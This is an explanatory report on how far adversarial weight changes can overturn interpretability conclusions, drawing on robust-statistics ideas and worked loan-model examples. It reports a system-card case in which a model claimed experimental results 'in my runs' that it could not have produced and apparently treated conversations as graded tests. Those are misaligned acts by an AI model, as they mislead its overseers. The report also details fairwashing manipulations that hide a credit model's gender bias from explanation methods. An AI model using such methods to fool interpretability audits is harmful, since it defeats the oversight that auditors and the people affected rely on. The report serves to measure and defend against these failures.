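# How Much Adversarial Weight Change Can Interpretability Conclusions Withstand?

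## What does it mean for a weight change to overturn an interpretability conclusion?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its designers choose the general form of the function, and a long list of numbers, called weights, determines the rest. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The trained network can be written as f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the list of weights. Once the design is fixed, w determines everything the network does, and therefore everything an interpretability method finds in it.

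Very different values of w can produce almost the same outputs. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) illustrates this with two decision boundaries that classify the same test points about equally well but slope in different directions near them. An interpretability method based on the slope will give a different explanation for each. Suppose someone uses such a method on a network and concludes that gender is its most important input. If a small weight change leaves the network's outputs nearly the same but makes the method rank income first, the change has overturned that conclusion.

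### Five kinds of method

An attribution map gives each input feature or pixel a score for how much it contributed to one output. The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output score S changes with each input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) divides the absolute value of the gradient for input j by the sum of absolute values over all inputs, |∂S/∂xⱼ| ÷ Σᵢ|∂S/∂xᵢ|, so that the scores for an image add up to one. Other methods calculate the scores differently. A typical conclusion from such a map is "gender is the most important input to this loan decision".

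Feature visualization explains a part of the network rather than a single decision. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers either collect the dataset images that activate it most strongly or start from noise and adjust the image to maximize the neuron's activation. If the images all show snouts and floppy ears, they conclude that the neuron detects dogs.

For every input, the intermediate layers of a network produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labeled examples to predict a concept. If the probe does well on new examples, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the concept internally. Anthropic used probes for emotions in its welfare assessment of one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview.

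Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of activation patterns, called "features", and approximates the original activations for each input as a sum of a few of them. People then label the features by looking at what activates them. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods Anthropic applied to Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". A conclusion from this method might be that the "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model wrote a particular message.

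A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. They usually test this by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. For example, they might conclude that a few attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one word to another, carry out a task. Attribution graphs serve a similar purpose by tracing how features influence one another to produce an output. Anthropic tried them alongside sparse autoencoder features when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

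### The explanation and the conclusion

Each of these methods yields a map, a picture, a score or a list of parts, and somebody then has to decide what it means. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as the information that passes from the model to the user. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, treats interpretation as a separate, later step in which a person assigns meaning to that information. An interpretability conclusion is the result of this later step, put as a yes-or-no statement.

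Either can happen without the other. The invented scores below illustrate this for a loan model before and after two different weight changes. The conclusion being tested is "gender is the most important input".

| | Gender | Income | Age | Debt | Total shift in scores | Rank correlation with original | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.19 | – | – | holds |
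| Change A | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.8 | overturned |
| Change B | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.4 | holds |

Change B moves the map forty times as far as change A and leaves the conclusion stronger than before. Change A barely moves the map, but it overturns the conclusion because gender led income by only 0.01. Rank correlation, one of the two measures that Ghorbani and colleagues use to compare maps, also makes B look more damaging. Their other measure is the overlap between the k highest-scoring inputs before and after the change. With k = 1 it gives the right answer here, because the conclusion depends only on which input scores highest. With k = 2 it wrongly makes B look more damaging, because A keeps both of the top two inputs and B keeps only one.

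Many conclusions are vaguer than this one. "The classifier looks at the animal and not the background" has no obvious point at which it stops being true, so researchers have to choose a threshold. Heo and colleagues chose theirs by comparing heatmaps with numerical scores during their manipulations and judging by eye where the explanation had clearly gone wrong. This is reasonable, but a different threshold would give a different count of successes.

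### Changing the weights and changing the input

Heo and colleagues define adversarial model manipulation as fine-tuning a trained model (training it further) to alter its explanations dramatically without significantly hurting its accuracy. The manipulator minimises the prediction error, as in ordinary training, plus λ times a penalty that is small when the explanations look the way the manipulator wants. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

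Earlier attacks on explanations mostly altered the input rather than the network. Ghorbani and colleagues hold the weights fixed and search for a perturbation δ that makes the explanation of x + δ as different as possible from the explanation of x, while changing no pixel by more than a set amount ε and keeping the predicted label the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts a geometric reason, due to Dombrowski and colleagues, why such attacks succeed against networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear. Their output is continuous across the boundary between two linear pieces, but their gradient jumps there, so a tiny step across a boundary can leave the prediction almost unchanged and still change a gradient-based map abruptly.

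A weight change can alter the explanations of all inputs at once, whereas an input attack works on one example at a time. Heo and colleagues found that the effect of their weight change carried over to images they had not used for fine-tuning, the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Anyone who can submit an example can try an input attack, but a weight change requires access to the model, so the person making it would usually be the developer.

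Weight changes can also overturn conclusions that input attacks cannot. Subhash and colleagues define robustness in terms of changes to the input. They note that under this definition, robustness is not an issue for global explanations, which describe the whole model, because these do not depend on any particular input. Circuits and synthetic images of what a neuron detects are global explanations, but they do depend on the weights.

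Manipulation means searching for the weight change that most easily breaks an explanation while keeping the model's behaviour nearly the same. Researchers sometimes randomise a network's weights to check that an explanation changes when the trained model is gone, but they don't try to preserve accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the model working, but its purpose is usually to teach the model something, and any effect on the explanations is a by-product.

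### Why the worst case matters without an attacker

Most people who rely on interpretability do not expect sabotage, but the worst case is still useful to them because it gives a bound. Suppose someone could show that no weight change smaller than size r overturns a conclusion if the network's behaviour stays within a stated tolerance, the behaviour budget. Then no fine-tuning or compression within these limits can overturn it either. The same holds for changes made by a developer who would rather hide a bias than repair it, a possibility that Heo and colleagues illustrate with an income-prediction model.

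Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to a coarse grid, for example. If the grid points are a distance s apart, rounding to the nearest one moves each weight by at most s/2, so the list of n weights moves by at most (s/2)√n in straight-line distance. This bound comes from elementary geometry, not from a published result about interpretability. If it is below r and the rounded model passes the behaviour check, the old conclusion still holds without repeating the analysis.

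A small r means that some small weight change overturns the conclusion, but ordinary fine-tuning may never move the weights in that direction. The bound also doesn't apply to fine-tuning that teaches a model substantially new behaviour, because that takes the model outside the budget.

Attacks can give an upper bound on r, but not a lower one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the active features of sparse autoencoders and similar tools can change substantially when an attacker rewords the input, although the underlying model may also behave differently on the reworded text. It adds that a successful attack shows only that the overlap between the two sets of features can fall at least that far, since another input might reduce it further. Likewise, if a manipulation within the behaviour budget overturns a conclusion after moving the weights a distance d, then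 r is at most d. If a manipulation fails, that may only mean that the search was poor.

This matters because people act on interpretability conclusions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes developers who use them to find mislabelled training data, edit a model's weights directly and remove unsafe behaviour. A team that edits the components it thinks are responsible for a behaviour is relying on a conclusion about a particular set of weights. If it applies the same edit to a later version of the model, it is also assuming that the conclusion still holds after the training in between.

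### A conclusion from a 2026 system card

Laboratories now include conclusions of this kind in the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, includes an examination of what the model's activations reveal about its motives. The two products have the same weights but different safeguards. The examination used a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at a given word and generates a description of it in English. An AI investigator used this tool on transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from its words or went beyond them.

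In one coding session, the model wrote that a new game strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run anything. The descriptions of its activations at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In other transcripts, the model seemed to be treating the conversation as a graded test without saying so. After human reviewers examined the flagged behaviours, Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated "significant misalignment concerns".

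This interpretability conclusion is a yes-or-no statement, drawn from a network's internal activations, that bears on whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic discloses that every activation in the analysis came from an early snapshot of the model, which was trained further before release. For the conclusion to apply to the released model, it must still hold after a weight change that nobody designed to break it. It may well hold, and Anthropic's wider assessment also draws on thousands of simulated test scenarios. But the analysis does not report how far the weights moved after the snapshot, or how far they would have had to move to reverse the finding.

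### The missing measurement

Published studies of manipulation also seldom report how far the weights moved, though they do report how far the explanations moved and how much accuracy fell. In one experiment by Heo and colleagues on VGG19, an image classifier, the manipulated model's heatmaps passed the threshold for successful fooling on 89.2% of the test images, while its accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.5%. Heo and colleagues list their learning rates and values of λ, but not the distance between the original and manipulated weights.

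The same oversight appears in other studies. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the field's evaluation methods into 41 groups, and the group that covers resilience to adversarial changes of the model contains four studies. They mention limiting the size of the weight difference only as a possible addition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that one can train a model to discriminate while two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, return innocuous explanations for it. The existence of such a model is worrying, but an auditor cannot learn from it how close a deceptive model lies to a given honest one.

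The problem hardly arises with input attacks, because the limit ε is part of the attack's definition. Ghorbani and colleagues can show a pair of images and state that no pixel differs by more than 8 units. Manipulation studies use loss of accuracy in place of that limit, but it is a poor measure of how far the weights have moved. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's function exactly the same, although its list of weights may have moved a long way. A slight change to a few sensitive weights, however, can visibly reduce accuracy. A loss of one percentage point could therefore come from either a small or a large change to the weights.

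## What do breakdown points and influence functions measure in statistics?

The breakdown point measures how much of a dataset can be corrupted before an estimate becomes useless. The influence function measures how fast the estimate changes when the corruption is very small. Both describe changes to data rather than to a network's weights, but they are a natural starting point for networks because they are defined in terms of the size of the change, which most manipulation studies leave out.

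### The breakdown point

Suppose five households report that their weekly profit changed by −2, −1, 1, 3 and 9 dollars after they took out a small loan (invented numbers). The mean is 2 and the median, the middle value, is 1. If a clerk mistypes the 9 as 1,000,000, the median stays at 1 but the mean jumps to 200,000.2, and a larger error could increase it without limit. Two wrong entries can't move the median outside the range from −2 to 9, because the three correct entries still outnumber them. Three wrong entries can move it anywhere.

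Hampel introduced the breakdown point in the late 1960s, and Donoho and Huber later gave it a simpler form for finite samples, as Davies and Gather recount in *The Breakdown Point* (2007). The finite-sample breakdown point is k/n, where n is the number of points in the sample and k is the smallest number of them whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 1/n, or 1/5 in the example. For the median it is (n+1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which is 3/5 for five households and approaches one-half as the sample grows. No estimator that shifts along with the data, so that adding 10 to every value adds 10 to the estimate, has a higher breakdown point than the median. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that a broader family of estimators, which limit the effect of any single point, also reaches one-half.

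The breakdown point can depend on the sample. Davies and Gather show this with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread equal to the median of the values' distances from their median. In their sample of 11 values, five are equal to 1.3. Changing one other value to 1.3 reduces the deviation to zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread, so the breakdown point is 1/11. In a sample of 11 without repeated values, it is 5/11. The breakdown point can also depend on how one measures the distance between two distributions. For a continuous distribution, the median absolute deviation breaks down at 1/4 under one standard distance and at 1/2 under another.

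### The influence function

To calculate an influence function, mix a small share ε of extra weight on a value d into the original distribution F, see how much the estimate T changes, and divide by ε. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give the standard definition, in which δ_d is a distribution with all its weight on d:

IF(d; T, F) = lim as ε → 0 of [T((1−ε)F + εδ_d) − T(F)] ÷ ε

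For the five households, the mean of the mixture is (1−ε)·2 + εd = 2 + ε(d−2), so the influence of a value d on the mean is d − 2. For example, putting 1% of the weight on an extra value of 9 raises the mean from 2 to 2.07. Since d − 2 grows without limit as d grows, a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount.

Take a smooth distribution with median m and density f(m) at that point, and replace a small fraction ε of it with values at d. If d lies above m, the new median m′ satisfies (1−ε)F(m′) = 1/2, where F(m′) is the share of the original distribution below m′. F(m′) is then about 1/2 + ε/2, so the median moves up by about ε/(2f(m)). Dividing this shift by ε gives the median's influence, which is 1/(2f(m)) for any d above m and −1/(2f(m)) for any d below it, however far away d is. For a standard normal distribution, these values are about 1.25 and −1.25.

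The influence function can mislead for a list of five separate numbers, because the list is not a smooth distribution. As the extra weight ε on a value of 9 grows, the median stays at exactly 1 until ε reaches 1/6, then jumps to 3. The influence function measures only the initial rate of change, which is zero, so it doesn't reveal the jump.

An estimator can also do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. *A local breakdown property of robust tests in linear regression* studies regression estimators that rely only on residuals, the vertical gaps between the data points and the fitted line. Their breakdown points can be as high as one-half, but they all have a breakdown slope of zero, which measures stability under small amounts of contamination. An estimator may therefore stay finite when nearly half the data are bad and still be unstable when only a few points are bad.

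### From estimates to decisions

People usually care more about whether wrong data would change their conclusion than whether it could make the estimate arbitrarily large. Changing the conclusion can take far fewer wrong entries. Suppose someone concluded from the five households that the typical household gained from its loan, because the median is positive. Changing the 1 to −5 makes the median −1 and reverses the conclusion. One wrong entry in five is enough, even though the median's breakdown point is three in five.

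The work by He builds on a 1990 paper with Simpson and Portnoy that extended these ideas from estimates to statistical tests. For a test of whether a treatment works, the power breakdown function gives the amount of contamination that would hide a real effect of a given size. The level breakdown function gives the amount that would make data with no effect look like data with an effect of a given size. Neither function depends on the scale of the test statistic. Replacing the statistic with its logarithm changes how far it moves under contamination, but not how much contamination it takes to reverse the decision.

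Conclusions in economics can similarly depend on assumptions. A study might conclude that a treatment has a positive average effect by assuming that who received it was random. In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), Masten and Poirier start from the conclusion and look for the weakest assumption that still supports it. If the analysis relies on two kinds of assumption, the weakest combinations that support the conclusion form a curve called the breakdown frontier. Readers can then judge whether the real situation is likely to lie on the side of the curve where the conclusion holds.

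### The smallest set of data that reverses a conclusion

Broderick and colleagues look for the smallest share of a sample whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. Checking every subset is impractical, because there are more than a billion ways to drop just four points out of 400, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years. They therefore estimate this share with a method they call the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP).

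Each data point starts with a weight of 1, and dropping it means setting that weight to 0. These weights determine how much each data point counts and are unrelated to the weights of a neural network. The conclusion's margin is a number that is positive while the conclusion holds and reaches zero where it flips. For "the effect is positive", the margin is the estimated effect. For "the effect is positive and statistically significant", it is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

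The next step is to calculate ψₙ, the rate at which the margin changes with the weight of point n. Calculus gives all of these rates from the original fit, without repeating the analysis. Up to a factor of N, the number of data points, they are values of the influence function. The approximation then assumes that the effects of dropping several points simply add up:

margin after dropping a set of points ≈ original margin − sum of ψₙ over the set

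Under this assumption, the most damaging points are those with the largest positive ψₙ. The analyst sorts the points by ψₙ and adds the values, largest first, until the total exceeds the margin. If this takes M points, the estimated proportion is M/N. Broderick and colleagues write the formulas with the opposite sign, but the procedure is the same.

Finally, the analyst drops those M points and reruns the original analysis. The resulting change is a lower bound on the largest change that dropping M points can cause, because the worst possible set would change the result at least as much. If the conclusion flips, the analyst has proved that it is fragile, regardless of how accurate the approximation was. If it doesn't flip, dropping a different set of M points may still flip it.

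The five households show why the re-run matters. Suppose the conclusion is that the mean change in profit is positive, so the margin is 2. Each ψₙ is the household's value minus 2, divided by 5, which gives −0.8, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. The approximation predicts that dropping the 9 lowers the mean to 0.6 and that dropping the 3 as well lowers it to 0.4. No other household has a positive ψₙ, so according to the approximation no removal can make the mean negative. But re-running the calculation on the remaining three households gives a mean of −0.67. Two households out of five is far too large a share for a method designed for small removals.

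A large sample does not protect a conclusion against this kind of fragility. Broderick and colleagues show that, within the approximation, dropping a share α of the data can flip a conclusion when the margin divided by the noise is no greater than a number they call the shape. The noise is the standard error multiplied by √N. The shape depends mainly on α. When α is 1%, the shape is about 0.027 if the influence values follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed 0.0995. Statistical significance requires the estimate divided by the noise to be above 1.96/√N, which keeps falling as the sample grows, whereas the shape settles at a constant. In the normal case, the two thresholds cross at about 5,400 data points. In larger samples, dropping 1% of the data can change the sign of a statistically significant effect.

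### What happened in published studies

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known economic experiments, including Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Researchers who later surveyed 23,741 participants found that coverage improved all seven of their measures of health, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. For most of these measures, dropping around half a percent of the sample reverses the sign of the effect.

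The table gives the share of data the method dropped to produce each kind of reversal. The Oregon figures are for the effect of having coverage rather than of winning the lottery.

| Result | Opposite sign | Changed significance | Significant result with opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Medicaid: health not poor | 0.66% | 0.43% | 0.94% |
| Oregon Medicaid: days unimpaired by poor health | 0.33% | 0.05% | not reached at 0.66% |
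| Mexico microcredit: household profit | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| Mexico cash transfers: poor households, last period | 6.63% | 4.14% | 9.37% |
| Mexico cash transfers: other households, last period | 0.70% | 0.07% | not reached at 2.16% |

The 0.05% in the Oregon results is 10 people. In the microcredit study, which tested whether access to small loans raised business profits, removing one household out of 16,561 changes the estimated effect from a loss of 4.55 dollars per two weeks to a gain of 0.40. The original estimate was not statistically significant, so its sign was never firm evidence. Dropping 15 households, however, produces a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars.

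The cash-transfer results for poor households are much sturdier. Reversing the sign requires removing 697 households, or 6.63% of the sample, and producing a significant negative effect requires removing 9.37%. But removing 4.14% is enough to make the original result statistically insignificant, so how robust a study is depends on which conclusion one draws from it.

The same programme may also have affected other households in the villages that received the money. The original researchers had already removed households with very high consumption from this part of the data, a usual precaution against outliers, but dropping three more households is still enough to make the effect insignificant.

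### Where the approximation fails

The re-run confirmed the prediction in almost all of these cases, but Broderick and colleagues report one clear failure. They combined seven microcredit studies in a single model and looked at how much the effect of the loans varied between countries. They used the method to choose 0.5% of the data whose removal should have reduced the logarithm of this variation from −2.31 to −4.07. In the re-run, the logarithm rose to −0.15. Variation cannot fall below zero, and a straight-line approximation can be badly wrong close to such a boundary.

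Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for cases where AMIP fails in ordinary linear regression. They generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000, which changed the fitted slope to nearly +1. AMIP should have selected this outlier to drop. It selected one of the ordinary points instead, and re-running the regression without that point left the slope's sign unchanged. In linear regression, the influence score ψₙ is the product of a point's residual and a term that reflects how unusual its x-value is. An extreme outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual almost vanishes, and the other term also shrinks towards zero, so the point appears to have almost no influence even though it determines the result.

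Outliers can also mask one another's influence. When Huang and colleagues added a cluster of 10 distant points to 1,000 ordinary ones, the slope of the fitted line changed from −0.99 to 0.52. Removing one of the 10 barely moves the line because the other nine remain, so the sum of their separate effects greatly underestimates their combined effect. The same thing happened in real data on gene activity in 65,539 mouse brain cells. Dropping 172 cells reverses the sign of the relationship between two genes, but dropping the cells AMIP selected did not, even though it could select up to 656.

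A slower method passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. It calculates the exact effect of dropping each point, removes the most damaging one, refits the regression and repeats. With 75,000 data points and 50 variables, this took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for AMIP. One can construct artificial datasets that defeat the slower method, but the researchers found no realistic example.

*Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) extended the approximation to Bayesian analyses that rely on random simulation. The extended approximation was accurate for linear regression but gave mixed results for hierarchical models, which estimate effects for many groups at once.

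Rankings pose a different problem because they change in jumps and so have no useful derivative. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) faced this problem in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, which examines biological studies that summarise their findings as a top-ten list of gene sets. They had to devise a separate approximation for the list, and found that dropping one cell out of more than 1,000 could change two or three of the ten entries. Many interpretability conclusions, such as "gender is the most important input", are also rankings. One way to avoid the problem is to compare gender with each other input separately, since the difference between two scores can change smoothly.

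### From data points to network weights

Much of this procedure would also work for a network, although these statistical papers do not propose it. An interpretability conclusion has a margin, such as gender's attribution score minus income's, and one can often calculate how that margin changes with each of the network's weights. This suggests a direction in which to move the weights. One then recalculates the explanation to check whether the conclusion has flipped, just as one re-runs the analysis after dropping data. The combined effect of changing several weights, like that of dropping several outliers, may differ from the sum of their separate effects, so AMIP's failures suggest taking many short steps and recalculating the direction each time. The breakdown frontier also has a counterpart, a curve showing the smallest weight change that overturns the conclusion for each behaviour budget.

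Machine-learning researchers already use influence functions to trace a model's outputs to its training data. Huang and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang on this use. The method estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted for less and the model's weights adjusted accordingly, so the weights change only through training. Someone testing an interpretability conclusion instead changes the weights directly and can move them in directions that no removal of training data would produce. A conclusion could therefore hold after the loss of any single training example but fail after a small, deliberate weight change.

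The original breakdown point is less useful for networks than the versions that concern decisions. The definition Davies and Gather use requires that estimates can be arbitrarily far apart. Attribution scores that add up to one, like those of Ghorbani and colleagues, cannot be, so by this definition they would never break down, even if a different input became the most important.

It is also harder to say how large a weight change is. Corruption in a dataset can be measured as the fraction of data points changed, because each counts as one whether a clerk misrecorded it by a dollar or by a million. Corruption of 1% then means the same in a survey of 1,000 households as in one of 100,000. The fraction of weights changed is less informative, because some weights are far more sensitive than others. A single weight can also change by any amount, so there is no natural maximum to call 100%. One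 has to choose a way of measuring distance, and the choice can matter a great deal. For example, changing the distance measure doubled the breakdown point of the median absolute deviation from 1/4 to 1/2.

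## How is the smallest overturning weight change defined and calculated?

The overturning radius is the size of the smallest weight change that flips an interpretability conclusion while the network's behaviour stays within its budget. Write w for the original weights, Δ for the change and m for the conclusion margin. Let B(Δ) be how far the change moves the network's outputs on a set of reference inputs, and let β be the behaviour budget. Then:

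r = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which m(w + Δ) ≤ 0 and B(Δ) ≤ β

Here ‖Δ‖ is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Other measures of distance give different radii. If no change meets both conditions, the radius is infinite.

This report coins the term "overturning radius" and adapts its definition from earlier work. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, look for the smallest weight change that gives a network a specified new output, whereas the overturning radius keeps the outputs and changes the explanation. It needs a limit on behaviour and a limit on weight distance, which two earlier papers use separately. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) limits behaviour by studying the "Rashomon set", which contains every model whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model,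 however different the models are inside. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) limits weight distance. It examines whether a counterfactual explanation, an altered input that would have received a different decision, stays valid for every model whose weights lie within a distance δ of the original.

One can also fix the distance and ask how much damage is possible:

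D(ρ) = the largest fall in m for which ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ and B(Δ) ≤ β

The conclusion flips when D(ρ) is at least as large as the original margin, so r is the smallest ρ for which this holds. Broderick and colleagues use the same two quantities for dropped data. The fixed-distance version suits conclusions with no obvious flipping point, such as "the classifier looks at the animal", because one can report how far the heatmap moves without first choosing a threshold.

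However, comparisons at a single distance can be misleading. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, studied image classifiers built to resist input attacks. When they varied the permitted attack size, 17 of the classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, moved at least five places in the ranking. Reporting D for a range of distances, or reporting r, is safer.

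### A first-order estimate

For small changes, calculus gives a good approximation of the margin. Let a be the margin's gradient with respect to the weights, the list of rates at which m changes with each weight. Then:

m(w + Δ) ≈ m + a·Δ

The product a·Δ multiplies each weight's change by its rate and adds up the results. The shortest Δ that brings m + a·Δ to zero points in the direction opposite to a and has length m/‖a‖. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the same formula for input attacks, with pixels in place of weights and a classifier's score in place of the margin.

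This estimate ignores whether the weight change Δ alters the model's outputs. To keep the outputs on the reference inputs fixed to first order, Δ must satisfy JΔ = 0, where J is the table of rates at which each output on each reference input changes with each weight. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) notes that the remaining error is proportional to the square of the size of Δ, so halving Δ cuts the error to about a quarter.

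Let P be the projection onto these output-preserving directions. Applied to any vector, it keeps the part that leaves the outputs alone and removes the rest. If Δ lies entirely in these directions, then a·Δ equals (Pa)·Δ, which can't be lower than −‖Pa‖ × ‖Δ‖. Bringing the margin to zero therefore requires ‖Pa‖ × ‖Δ‖ to be at least m, which gives:

r ≈ m ÷ ‖Pa‖

The change that achieves this is −m·Pa ÷ ‖Pa‖². The derivation is our own, not taken from the papers above, and uses only standard linear algebra. Projection never lengthens a vector, so holding the outputs fixed can raise the estimate but never lower it.

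If Pa is zero, every direction that lowers the margin also changes the outputs, and no small change works to first order. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, found something similar in belief networks, which calculate probabilities from tables of simpler ones. In their example, people are reported to be leaving a building but nobody has seen smoke, and the network gives a 0.50 probability that someone tampered with the alarm. They used their software to find which single table entry would have to change, and by how much, to raise this to 0.65. Increasing the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 is enough. No change to any single entry for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving is enough, however large.

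In a large neural network, Pa is unlikely to be zero unless the explanation method is designed to make it so. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) held the outputs of an image classifier with 22 million weights steady on 512 images. Each image has 1,000 class scores, so this imposes at most 512,000 conditions on the weights. That leaves at least 21 million independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any of those scores to first order.

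Their method also suggests how to handle a budget slightly above zero. It shrinks each part of the gradient according to how strongly that direction affects the outputs, instead of removing every direction that affects them. This gives (I + H/μ)⁻¹ times the gradient, where H describes how quickly the squared output error grows in each direction, I is the identity matrix and μ sets how strict the method is. If the margin is treated as linear with gradient a, minimising ‖Δ‖ under a small limit on the squared error gives the direction (I + H/μ)⁻¹a. This approaches a as μ becomes very large and Pa as μ approaches zero.

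### The credit model

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes a model small enough to solve exactly. A bank decides on loans with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of approval. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is scaled to a maximum of 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the model discriminates severely against women.

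To hide this, the bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 times income and starts with a weight of 0. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add any multiple t of (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights without changing a single output:

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + t × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 0.1 + 0.4t, −t)

Anders and colleagues set t to 1,000, and the explanations then suggest that the model relies on income and taxes rather than gender. They also prove a more general theorem that covers other kinds of classifiers. They did not look for the smallest t that works, so the radii below are new calculations based on their model.

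The simplest explanation is the gradient of the total score, which for this model is the list of weights. "Gender matters most" is true as long as gender's weight is the largest of the three in absolute value.

Suppose first that there is no behaviour constraint. Gender leads income by 0.8. Lowering gender's weight and raising income's weight each reduce this lead at a rate of 1, so ‖a‖ is √2 and the radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The new weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0). This model discriminates less than the old one, since a woman with the highest income now has a 50% chance of approval, up from 31%. The definition needs a behaviour budget because this change overturned the conclusion by making it false.

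With the outputs fixed, the bank can only vary t. Taxes match gender in size at t = 0.9, when the weights are (0.9, 0.46, −0.9), whereas income doesn't match gender until t = 2. The vector (0, 0.4, −1) has length √1.16, or about 1.077, so the radius is 0.9 × 1.077, or about 0.97. The first-order formula gives the same answer by dividing gender's lead over taxes, 0.9, by ‖Pa‖, which is 1/1.077. It is exact here because everything is linear until a weight changes sign.

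Income's score started closer to gender's than taxes' did, but taxes overtook gender after a smaller weight change. Testing a conclusion about which input ranks first therefore requires calculating a radius for each rival and taking the smallest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do the same when an image could be pushed into any of several wrong classes.

A small behaviour budget lowers the radius. If the bank tolerates a shift of up to 0.1 in any applicant's total score, which changes the probability of approval by at most 2.5 percentage points, the radius falls from 0.97 to about 0.87. The weights at that point are (0.8, 0.42, −0.8).

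Another common explanation multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. For the highest earner, income is 1 and taxes are 0.4. A man with this income has scores of 0.9 for gender, 0.1 + 0.4t for income and −0.4t for taxes. A woman's scores are the same except for the sign of the gender score. Multiplying by the small tax value shrinks the tax score, so income is now the first to match gender in magnitude, at t = 2. The radius is 2 × 1.077, or about 2.15.

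Anders and colleagues also propose an explanation designed to resist this manipulation. They project the gradient onto the directions in which real applicants can differ, which removes any component along (0, 0.4, −1). The projected gradient is about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for the original weights and stays exactly the same for every value of t. Pa is therefore zero. Because the model is linear, larger changes don't alter the explanation either, so the radius is infinite.

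| Explanation | Radius with no behaviour constraint | Radius with outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Input times gradient, highest earner | 0.57 | 2.15 |
| Gradient projected onto the data | 0.60 | infinite |

Projection does very little when the outputs are free to change, as the first column shows. It ties the explanation to the model's behaviour on real applicants, so it protects a conclusion only from changes that preserve that behaviour.

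The published multiple of 1,000 is 500 times what is needed to hide gender from the highest earner's input-times-gradient explanation. The required multiple is larger for poorer applicants because a smaller income makes both financial scores smaller. For an applicant whose income is a fraction u of the highest, it is 2.25/u − 0.25, which is 4.25 at half the top income and 22.25 at a tenth of it. The lowest simulated income in the example is 250. If the highest were 25,000, the poorest applicant's explanation would require a multiple of about 225, so a bank could hide gender from every applicant's explanation with less than a quarter of the published change.

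The excess also makes the manipulation easier to detect. Suppose an auditor tests the model on an invented woman who has the top income but pays no tax. Her chance of approval is 31% under the original model and 39% at t = 0.9, which is just enough to bring taxes level with gender in the gradient explanation. At t = 1,000, she is practically certain to be approved.

Even the radius of 0.97 is larger than the length of the original weight vector, which is 0.91. The radii also depend on the units of the inputs. If the bank rescaled taxes to run from 0 to 1, like income, the 0.97 would become 1.13, although the model would make the same decisions.

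### Searching for an overturning change

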